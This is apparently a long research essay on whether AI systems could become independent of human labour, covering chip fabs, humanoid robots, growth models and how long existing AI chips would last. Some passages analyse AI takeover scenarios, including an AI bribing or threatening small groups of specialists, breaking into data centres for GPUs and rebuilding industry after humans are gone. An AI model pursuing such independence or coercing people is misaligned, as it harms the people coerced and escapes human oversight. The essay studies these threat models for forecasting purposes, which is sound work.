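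Samsung's plans for fab robots go further than anything it has shown in use. In March 2026 it showed a video of a humanoid robot taking a part from a delivery robot and servicing a tool, 아시아경제 reported. Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots on 1 September, but the team was still working out where the robots would travel and how to store parts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. In late November, Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) found no figures for how long the robots take to do a job or how often people have to step in.

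### Construction, transport and power

Construction is hard to automate because the site changes every day. Machines lift steel and pour concrete, and some welding heads move around a pipe automatically, but people still fit the pipes, pull the cables and deal with whatever doesn't match the drawings. At its busiest, TSMC's Arizona site had more than 10,000 construction workers.

Some taxis and trucks now drive themselves, but freight also needs loading and unloading. At automated ports, driverless vehicles carry containers across the yard, while people climb onto the ships to fasten and release the containers. A large cargo ship has a crew of about twenty, partly because its engines may need repairs far from land.

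A gas-fired power station can run with a few dozen staff, and a solar farm with fewer. Overhauls need larger crews, as at chemical plants. Grid operators use software to match supply with demand, but roughly 120,000 people in the United States install and repair power lines. They have to be spread across the country because storms and faults happen all over it.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Factories, stairs and hand tools are designed for people, so humanoid robots might take over the remaining jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Most went to other kinds of work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives the shares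 below, and the numbers of robots are calculated from them.

| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Producing data and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

TSMC alone has more than eight times as many technicians as the number of humanoids that went into manufacturing worldwide in those six months.

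Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 humanoids in the same period and put more than 70 per cent of them in industrial and commercial uses, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint's shares also add up to about 70 per cent if "commercial" includes shows and visitor guides, so the two firms' breakdowns may be closer than they seem.

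Humanoid robot shipments rose again in the third quarter, to more than 16,000. But factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Ethan Qi of Counterpoint in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). An AI in the salvage case would therefore inherit tens of thousands of humanoids, few of which had done industrial work.

In one of the longest factory trials, Figure AI's robot Figure 02 spent 11 months at BMW's South Carolina plant, placing metal parts in fixtures for welding. It helped build more than 30,000 cars, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). Its successor arrived in June 2026 to sort loose parts from large containers, which is harder because the parts lie in no fixed position. Both jobs are quite different from fab maintenance work such as finding a leak in an etcher.

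Chip factories are at an earlier stage with humanoid robots. GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, in early 2027. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, plans to put more than 100 humanoids in its older fabs over the next few years. So far it has shown a video of one loading a wafer carrier into a machine. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* points out that specialised equipment already does this in newer fabs.

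Price no longer looks like the main obstacle to replacing fab workers with humanoid robots. AgiBot, the Chinese company that leads the market, took in close to $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot, since some of the revenue may have come from other products. TSMC's production workers in Taiwan earn a little over $30,000 a year on average, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. A robot that could replace one of them would pay for itself in about a year if it rarely needed repair, but there is little public evidence on how long humanoids last in factory work.

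### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens within twenty and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never does.

In their June 2026 dialogue, Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't more useful already. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee puts more weight on the robots' bodies, especially their hands, because human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right amount of force. The moderator, Clara Collier, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn human dexterity. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this,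 as lidar does for self-driving cars.

Lam gave Dextro a special attachment for each job, so it doesn't need a hand and doesn't settle the question. A better test would be to have an experienced technician try to service an etcher by remotely controlling a humanoid robot. If the technician succeeded, the robot's hardware would be good enough, and the problem would be its software.

Lee's next objection is durability. A person can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs within days. How much this matters depends on who does the repairs. If a robot works for M hours between failures, and each repair takes h hours of robot labour, then robots spend a fraction

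h / M

of their working time on repairs. With a failure after every 100 hours of work and an 8-hour repair, that is 8 per cent, which an AI could afford. If the robots failed after every 10 hours, it would be 80 per cent. Spare parts are a bigger worry. A million robots that each needed one new part a week would use 52 million parts a year, and the AI would need factories to make them.

Third, Lee expects companies to use specialised robots for 95 to 99 per cent of each job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. They could expand production for years without automating the rest. TSMC's figures partly support this. Pay and benefits for its 90,000 employees average $136,000 each, or about $12 billion a year in total, which is roughly a tenth of its revenue. Replacing all of them would save money but wouldn't change the business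 much unless it also let TSMC build fabs faster. An AI trying to become independent of people would have a reason to automate the last 1 per cent even at a loss.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these remaining jobs. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology could do the work. Respondents to the SEMI survey expect to need about eight years to automate routine maintenance alone, in one of the best-funded parts of the chain. That seems to count against Cotra's view, but the respondents may have been picturing robots like Dextro. If a general-purpose robot could repair existing tools, fabs wouldn't have to wait for new tool designs.

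Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments at least tripled in a year, which supports Cotra's view. Lee also said he would watch the robots' capabilities, cost and repairability, and robots that greet visitors at theme parks reveal little about these. On present evidence, a ten-year forecast seems to require a breakthrough in general-purpose robotics soon, while a fifty-year forecast assumes that the practical problems will stay hard even for much better AI.

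### How many people, and with what skills?

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population, and nobody seems to have published a proper count since. She wants someone to map the whole chain, record what people and robots do at each stage, and track how the number of people changes.

Any count of the workers needed would depend on how far up the supply chain it went. Chip companies directly employ perhaps two or three million people, so most of Cotra's tens of millions must work in other industries. A copper mine sells only a tiny part of its output to chipmakers, but an AI that needed the copper would have to keep some version of the mine running. If it relied on human miners, it would also need people to produce their food.

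Automation could also reduce the hours of work much faster than the number of people needed. Lee points out that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what the robots can't. A site that always needs one person on duty needs a staff of about five, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill. If the chain had 20,000 such sites, it would need 100,000 people, however little each did. If most repairs could wait a day or two, travelling crews could cover many sites, and the chain would need far fewer people.

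Lee thinks a society run by AI through people with cameras and earpieces would still need tens of millions of those people. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, and Lee said no.

The skills of these people matter as much as their number. An AI already in control could replace anyone who refused to do work that took a week to learn, but if the work took ten years to learn, even a few hundred specialists could stop production by walking out. A small group is also easier to bribe or threaten, and some of its members might help willingly. Cotra thinks the possibility of getting people's cooperation in these ways becomes very important for takeover scenarios once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds. An AI population that needed ten thousand people would fail her test of self-sufficiency, like one that needed ten million, but it would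 have to win over or coerce only a thousandth as many.

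## How fast could AI expand the existing chip industry?

In the expansion case, technicians, toolmakers and miners are still at work, and AI helps them make more chips. Estimates of how much it could help vary widely. An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States expects AI to raise annual growth in advanced chipmaking capacity from 14 per cent to about 17 or 18 per cent. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. Over three years, 18 per cent annual growth would multiply capacity by about 1.6, while doubling every year would multiply it by eight.

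### A fab engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer, writing in a personal capacity, imagines an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. His baseline is growth of 7 per cent a year for chipmaking as a whole and, from a SEMI projection, 14 per cent a year for processes of 7 nm and below. He expects AI to make both rates 20 to 30 per cent higher over the next two or three years, which would raise growth in advanced chips to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent a year. Advanced capacity would then double in four to four and a half years instead of 5.3.

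He gives three main reasons why faster thinking wouldn't achieve more. ASML's suppliers need time to expand, however well an AI plans the work. (He puts ASML's output at about 65 EUV scanners a year. It sold fewer in 2025, which strengthens his point.) Fabs also have to run real wafers to raise their yield, because a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. Finally, some processes take a fixed time. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and engineers may have to run new equipment for weeks or months to find its faults.

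Even capable humanoid robots would hardly change his estimate. Specialised machines already do the production work in an advanced fab, so he thinks humanoids would mostly take over maintenance. A robot that fitted the wrong one of two similar seals could cause enormous losses, and fabs would test it for months before they trusted it. He doesn't see the supply of technicians as a hard limit. The chip industry expects a large shortage of them by 2030, but entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification about two years. AI could also help teach them.

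Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt disagree with the engineer about how much staffing limits chip production. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, they find that shortages of skilled and experienced staff will probably keep chip factories from supplying more than 10³⁶ arithmetic operations in total by 2034, though they still consider a large expansion plausible. If they are right, an AI that could do the work of those staff would remove one of the industry's main limits, and the engineer's estimate would be too low.

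The engineer is 70 to 80 per cent confident in his account of the bottlenecks, but he admits that the 20 to 30 per cent figure is a guess based on his own experience and on how long fabs have taken to expand. He would change his mind if, for example, AI helped ASML increase production from 65 scanners a year to more than 200 within two years.

### How many fabs at once?

His reasons explain why a new fab takes a long time. They don't explain why companies couldn't build many more of them at once. Suppose each round of building takes L years and multiplies capacity by m. Capacity then grows each year by a factor of

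m^(1/L)

With three-year rounds, the engineer's growth rate of 18.2 per cent a year multiplies capacity by 1.65 each round. Growth would be 26 per cent a year if each round doubled capacity, and 71 per cent if each round multiplied it by five, even though every fab still took three years. Building more fabs at once doesn't lengthen steps such as hardening concrete, which takes a month.

Several things keep m low today. An advanced fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion, and a chipmaker that builds too many can go bankrupt. Only a limited number of people have experience starting up a fab, and the suppliers of the most specialised tools have few factories. An AI that was confident of future demand, or that wanted the chips for itself, could ignore the financial risk. It could also supply expertise by copying itself. But it would still have to build more of ZEISS's 150-tonne measuring instruments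 before ZEISS could make many more mirrors.

Industry has sometimes expanded this fast. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year on average. But aircraft manufacturers could convert car plants and hire millions of workers, and car plants can't be converted to make EUV mirrors.

The engineer also considers robots mainly inside finished fabs, where they would add least. Suppose that labour accounts for a quarter of a fab's costs, and that output follows a rule economists often use:

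output = labour^0.25 × capital^0.75

Ten times as much labour in the same fabs would raise output by at most 78 per cent, since 10^0.25 is about 1.78. Even that is optimistic, because the tools are already in use most of the time. But if the extra workers, human or robot, also built ten times as many fabs and tools, output would rise tenfold. The strongest case for using robots is therefore in building fabs and making tools.

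### Building times and the memory shortage

The engineer estimates that an advanced fab takes two to four years to build, and TSMC's in Arizona took three and a half. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took only 32 months. Builders started in April 2022 and worked around the clock, and volume production began in December 2024. However, the Kumamoto fab makes older kinds of chip that don't need EUV.

Chipmaking tools take longer to obtain than to build. The engineer estimates that ASML takes four to five months to assemble an EUV scanner, or seven to nine months including installation at the fab. The usual wait of 12 to 18 months from order to delivery also includes time to get parts and time in the queue. This difference matters for forecasts because more factories can shorten the queue but not the time it takes to assemble each scanner.

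The memory shortage of 2026 shows how long chip supply can take to catch up with demand. An Nvidia H100 has five working stacks of eight memory chips. Each chip is roughly a square centimetre, so the H100 needs about five times as much silicon for memory as for the processor itself. As AI companies bought more of these stacks, memory makers moved production away from phones and computers, and memory prices rose across the market. In December 2025 Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several important customers. It had started building a new memory fab in Idaho in 2023 and expected the first wafers in mid-2027. High prices gave memory makers a strong reason to expand, but to have more supply in 2026 they would have had to start more fabs about three years earlier.

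Memory is the latest in a series of bottlenecks, according to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with him, lists advanced packaging in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, processor wafers and memory from 2026, and EUV scanners from 2028 to 2030. At the time of the interview, the largest technology companies were putting 30 per cent of their capital spending into memory.

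TSMC eased the packaging bottleneck by more than doubling its CoWoS capacity in 2024, and it planned to double it again in 2025, so parts of the chip industry can already grow at the pace Binder describes. But packaging doesn't need EUV scanners, and Patel expects ASML's output of those to rise from about 70 a year to about 100 by 2030, or roughly 9 per cent a year. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, which seems to summarise the same interview, describes EUV as the ultimate limit.

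The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than total wafer capacity because AI companies have outbid other buyers for wafers. This source of growth runs out as AI's share of wafers rises. A product that uses 10 per cent of wafers can grow tenfold by displacing all other products, but one that uses 70 per cent can grow by only 43 per cent. Patel says Nvidia alone has secured more than 70 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. Once AI has most of the advanced wafers, AI companies can get more computing power only from new fabs, higher yields or better chips.

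### Better chips and more chips

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two feedback loops through which AI could increase its own computing power. They work with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips run more capable AI, which designs better chips. This loop needs no robots or new fabs. Davidson and colleagues think that a fab can start producing a new design within weeks, but that it takes about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. They base the second estimate on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled roughly every 12 months.

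In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the fabs and run them. The additional chips run more AI, which designs better robots, and the robots build more fabs. The delay in this loop is the years it takes to build a fab.

A feedback loop doesn't always speed up. Let r be the number of times that output doubles when total effort so far doubles. If the effort available each year grows in step with output, then each doubling of output takes

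2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is 2, each takes 71 per cent as long as the last, and when r is 0.5, each takes twice as long. In the past, doubling all the effort put into hardware research has doubled computing power per dollar about five times. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower figure if only the thinking increases and not the laboratories and experiments, but they think it likely that r would still be above 1.

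Their argument about production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is 1 even if the technology never improves, and any improvement raises it. They put the chance that a loop could keep accelerating by itself at 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Both figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The higher figure also depends on robots being able to build every kind of equipment, including scanners, which the Samsung engineer doubts.

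Better chips could add a lot of computing power even if he is right about fabs. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). If computing power per wafer grew as fast, by about 41 per cent a year, then making 14 per cent more wafers each year would raise total computing power by 61 per cent a year (1.41 × 1.14 ≈ 1.61). Raising wafer growth to 18.2 per cent would increase that to 67 per cent. But if AI designers could double the computing power of each wafer every year, the total would grow by 128 per cent a year even if wafer growth stayed at 14 per cent. That might be hard, because some of the past improvement came from new nodes, which needed new tools and long rounds of yield learning.

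### How fast could robots build robots?

Forethought also estimates how quickly robots and their factories could double in number once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. One method divides the value of factories by the value they add each year. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much as their plant and equipment are worth. (Forethought's page gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) Running factories day and night and managing them better would shorten this to a year or less.

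The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price is based on using existing factories. Doubling the number of robots within months would require building new factories just as fast, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

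Both methods rely on prices, and Forethought presents them as a rough first attempt. Its final estimate is about a year in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix. Forethought also warns that one type of equipment could hold back everything else if it improves more slowly than the rest.

Forethought suggests that before such robots exist, AI could increase physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. The gains would come from better individual work, better-run companies and more people in manual jobs. A tenfold increase seems far too high for chips. A technician who works twice as well doesn't make an etcher run twice as fast, and advanced fabs are already well managed and run day and night.

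### Binder's growth model

Binder's model replaces these rough comparisons with government records of what each industry buys and owns. Its logic is easiest to see in an economy with one sector, which makes a single good and uses that good for everything. Let its output be Y a year, and define:

- a, the share of output that the economy uses up in production, as a steel mill uses up ore;
- b, the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, measured in years;
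- d, the share of capital that wears out each year;
- g, the growth rate.

The economy's capital is bY. Assume that labour is free and nobody consumes anything. The output left after production, (1 − a)Y, then has to replace worn-out capital and pay for growth:

(1 − a)Y = d × bY + g × bY

Dividing both sides by bY gives

g = (1 − a)/b − d

If a is 0.5, b is 0.6 years and d is 0.08, then g is about 0.75 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g, or 0.92 years.

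A construction delay makes capital more expensive. If a machine takes two years to build, the resources in it could have grown by a factor of exp(2g) in the meantime if the economy had invested them elsewhere, so the machine in effect costs that many times more. Suppose that 5 per cent of capital has a two-year delay, perhaps because it consists of fabs and their tools. Then

g = (1 − a) / (b × (0.95 + 0.05 × exp(2g))) − d

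Since g appears on both sides, it is easiest to solve for it by trial, which gives about 0.65 and a doubling time of 1.06 years. The slow 5 per cent costs 3.7 times as much as before, but it delays each doubling by less than two months. Even a five-year delay would lengthen the doubling time only to about 1.45 years.

The full model has 398 sectors and uses American data from 2017. Tables A, B and D take the place of a, b and d, and a list x gives the output of every sector:

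(I − A − D) x = g B x

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is the output each sector has remaining after supplying the others and replacing worn-out capital, and the right side is the new capital that growth requires. Only one combination of growth rate and output mix satisfies the equation and has every sector producing something. That rate is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest the economy can sustain if it reinvests everything.

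Binder then adds costs one at a time. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain. Each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost added | Growth rate, plants run as now | Growth rate, plants run around the clock | Doubling time around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
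| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These are continuous rates, so a rate of 0.59 means output grows by 80 per cent in a year. The delays are short, averaging one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Binder's example of good practice is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. TSMC's Kumamoto fab took almost six times as long to reach volume production.

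Binder assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace people, so his rates are conservative in this respect. In a later part of the series, he lets producers choose cheaper methods, including old ones that used more labour and less machinery, and gets doubling times of four to eight months. But he starts from full automation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. Binder writes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen.

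### The chip industry inside the model

In the comments on the first part of Binder's series, a reader wrote that he had expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck to doubling the economy's physical capital. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of that capital to matter much, and that the industry can compensate for long lead times by producing more. He added that he hadn't investigated the subject in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. The reader, still unconvinced, thought the answer depended on whether a huge increase in spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough. He suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling, even if they weren't at the first.

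The one-sector formula supports Binder's view of lead times. A delay of two years, or even five, slows growth only slightly if it affects only a small part of the economy's capital. Binder later modeled chip fabs with their own start-up delay and a 90-day production cycle, and setting delays separately for each industry hardly changed the overall growth rate.

Toolmakers can make up for a delay by building more tools only if they have the capacity. If the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.65 a year (nearly doubling annually), a toolmaker whose scanners take 18 months to build must start 2.7 times as many as its customers need today to meet demand when they are finished. If ASML now makes 70 scanners a year, doubling output annually would bring it to 1,120 a year after four years, but Patel expects about 100.

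Binder's tables can't reveal whether toolmakers could do this, for several reasons:

- The model has no foreign trade. The United States buys its EUV scanners from the Netherlands and most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, but in the model American industry makes everything itself, by American methods. A Dutch scanner therefore becomes one more product of an American machinery sector, as though that sector already knew how to build it.
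- The figures for capital per unit of output cover only about 70 broad industries. Binder gives each of his 398 sectors the average for the broad industry that it belongs to, so a fab needs no more capital for its output than an ordinary electronics factory does. The real requirement is certainly higher.
- The data on equipment have about 60 categories, too few to separate lithography from other industrial machinery.

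Binder found similar growth rates for other rich countries, but those calculations divide each economy into only 45 sectors, so they can't reveal a shortage of mirrors or scanners either.

More detailed tables would correct the capital figures and the delays, and the formula suggests that these corrections would lower the growth rate only moderately. The tables still wouldn't show how much a company such as ZEISS can multiply its capacity in one round of building, which is the most important figure. Input-output tables record what it takes to make a product in a working factory and leave out the process of learning to make something new.

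### Getting there from today's economy

Yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17.1 per cent of output, compared with 1.1 per cent in the United States now. Construction makes up 19.5 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent, and electronics 6.4 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent.

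Electronics would therefore have to grow almost sixfold relative to everything else. At the Samsung engineer's figure of 18.2 per cent growth a year, a sixfold increase takes more than ten years, even if the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Most electronics are much easier to make than leading-edge chips, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. But it suggests that slow chip production would do the most harm during the move to a fast-growing economy.

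The second part of Binder's series models this transition. He keeps consumption at or above today's level, holds trade where it is now, and assumes a planner directs all other output to the best investments. Because every industry needs energy, he measures the economy's size by the output of power stations and other utilities. If plants run around the clock and new capital works at once, that output doubles in 2.4 years. If new capital takes half a year to start producing, and the economy invests no more than half of its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse saves a few months at most, because people need most of them and many are houses.

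Binder's forecast for the first two years is slower than yearly doubling suggests, since energy output doesn't double in that time in any of his scenarios. Much of the gap between his forecast and the engineer's comes from differences in timeframe and assumptions. The engineer's estimate covers only the next two or three years, and he assumes an AI that does office work, while Binder assumes that machines have already replaced every worker.

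They would still disagree about chips. In Binder's transition, machinery output doubles within months. This calculation uses only 71 sectors, so it groups chip tools with tractors and printing presses. Taken literally, the result means that makers of ordinary machinery could be producing EUV scanners within months. That is hard to believe when ASML itself took almost ten years to deliver a high-NA scanner to full specification. If one of the larger sectors hides a chip bottleneck, it is most likely machinery.

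Slow growth in the chip industry wouldn't necessarily slow the whole economy, because automation might need few chips. Binder estimates that one server with eight AI processors could do the thinking of about 130 workers. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would then take 1.2 million servers, or 9.8 million processors. At 65 chips per wafer and a yield of 85 per cent, that is about 178,000 wafers, which a fab processing 50,000 a month could produce in less than four months. The memory would take about five times as much silicon as the processors.

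The estimate of computing power behind this calculation could plausibly be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. If the true figure is 100 times higher, the processors alone would need nearly 18 million wafers, a year's output from 30 such fabs, and that number would double each time the economy doubled. Chips would then be a serious bottleneck from the start. At the central estimate, an AI could expand mines, power stations and robot factories for years with only modest chip production, and use that time to build more toolmaking capacity.

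## How long could an AI run on the chips that already exist?

An AI in the salvage case has to build a working chip industry before failures leave it with too few working chips to run on. The time it has depends on how many chips it starts with, how fast they fail and how many it needs at once.

### Byrnes and his critic

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) discusses an AI that becomes far more capable than people while using very little computing power. A reader objected in the comments that such an AI would still depend on human industry, without which its chips and robots would stop working within weeks or months.

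Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which every human dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel, and it controls two robots. Each time the robots bring back another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. Byrnes asked what exactly would break in weeks or months. Solar panels last 30 years, GPUs (the processors that run most AI) reportedly last for decades, and one robot can repair another. That would give the copies the long time they would need to learn to run even a much simpler chip supply chain than today's.

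The reader answered that the grid would collapse within days. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so the AI wouldn't need a grid. He granted that many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but thought a resourceful engineer could work around this with car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panels. The reader then agreed that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

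They never settled how slowly, though the reader had guessed earlier in the exchange that AIs in this position would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. Byrnes's optimism also depends on one chip being enough for one mind, the AI having its own power supply, and its robots working.

### How many chips, and how many minds?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports about 20 million AI chips in data centres in 2026 and perhaps 200 million by the end of 2028. Byrnes thought an AI could find hundreds of millions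 of GPUs by breaking into data centres. That estimate was about ten times too high for AI chips in 2026, but it could be right within a few years. Homes also contain many gaming GPUs.

Byrnes's earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives 10¹⁴ operations a second as a conservative upper limit on what a human-level AI needs. One high-end gaming GPU can do about that many. One reader objected that GPUs run brain-like circuits far less efficiently than brains do. Another estimated that each mind would need 48 data-centre GPUs, or 960 if memory were the limit.

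These estimates give very different populations. At Binder's figure of 130 workers per eight-processor server, 16 million H100-equivalents could do the cognitive work of 260 million people. If each mind needs 960 H100-equivalents, the same chips could run about 17,000 minds, equal in number to a fifth of TSMC's workforce.

Limited memory makes household GPUs less useful than they look. A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It would fit on five H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, but would need 15 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, and those cards would exchange data over much slower connections. Byrnes expects future AI to need less memory. If he is wrong, the AI would have to rely mainly on data centres.

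### Interruptions and dead chips

Large AI clusters break down constantly, but their chips can outlast these breakdowns. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. The first link failure would stop a training job in under half an hour (five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes). But a failed link doesn't destroy a GPU, and an AI running as many separate copies would lose only the copies that used that link.

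The most commonly quoted failure rate is 9 per cent a year, which SpaceDaily attributes to a Meta study of its Llama model. Meta trained the model on 16,384 GPUs and recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. It traced 148 to GPUs or their connections and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 interruptions amount to 1.3 per cent of the GPUs in 54 days, or 9 per cent a year. Some of those GPUs may have worked again after a restart or repair, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower.

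IBM's hardware failure rates look much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) puts them at 2 to 5 per cent a month and reports that many of the failures needed repairs by the manufacturer. Even 2 per cent a month comes to about 24 per cent a year. In the salvage case, the AI would have no manufacturer to call, but it could take parts from other servers.

Titan, the main supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2018, provides a longer record. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs and counts 4,220 first failures of two kinds: serious memory errors and lost contact with the main processor. Either could lead to replacement, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If every GPU had run for six years, the failure rate would be 3.6 per cent a year, but many ran for less, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

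From about 2016, many of Titan's GPUs failed because silver sulphide corroded a resistor on the circuit board, not because of a fault in the processor, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The laboratory replaced the failed GPUs. An AI that couldn't buy new ones would have good reason to replace the resistor instead, so some failures that count as permanent today would be repairable.

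Sources also disagree about how long AI chips last in total. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports that an unnamed Google engineer gave one to three years for heavily used GPUs and said that lighter use would extend this. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke collects evidence for longer lives. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Goedecke also quotes an anonymous claim that an academic cluster lost less than 20 per cent of its GPUs in six years, which would be at most 3.7 per cent a year.

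Companies also retire working chips when newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI with no newer chips would keep them.

### The arithmetic of decay

If a fixed share of the surviving chips fails each year, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ exp(−rt)

where N₀ is the number at the start and r is the failure rate. For a stock of 16 million H100-equivalents, this gives:

| Failure rate per year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 50 years | H100-equivalents after 20 years |
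|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 13.1 million |
| 5% | 61% | 37% | 8% | 5.9 million |
| 9% | 41% | 17% | 1% | 2.6 million |
| 25% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 110,000 |

The records from Titan and the academic cluster suggest an annual failure rate of about 5 per cent. At that rate, only about five of the 16 million chips would still work after 300 years. So if the reader's guess about rebuilding time is right, Byrnes's AI would run out of chips before it finished rebuilding.

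Suppose the AI needs at least M chips. The stock lasts for

t = ln(N₀ / M) / r

If M is one million, the AI could run for 55 years at a failure rate of 5 per cent and 31 years at 9 per cent. The running time grows with the logarithm of the stock, so extra chips help less than one might expect. At 5 per cent, a stock ten times larger adds only 46 years, while halving the failure rate adds 55. For the same reason, a mistake about how many chips the AI needs is less serious than it sounds, but a large one still matters. If the AI needed ten million chips instead of one million, it could run for only nine years at 5 per cent.

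The formula assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones, and nobody has tested this for AI chips over decades. Most of the stock is very new. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), half of the world's peak AI computing power by mid-2026 came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which first shipped in volume around the end of 2024. If the failure rate started at 5 per cent a year and rose by one percentage point each year, 5 per cent of the chips would survive for twenty years, compared with 37 per cent at a constant rate.

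### Running chips gently

One reason chips wear out is electromigration. In a very thin wire, the moving electrons gradually push metal atoms along with them, until a gap opens and the wire breaks. Engineers estimate a wire's life with Black's equation:

life = A J^(−n) exp(E / kT)

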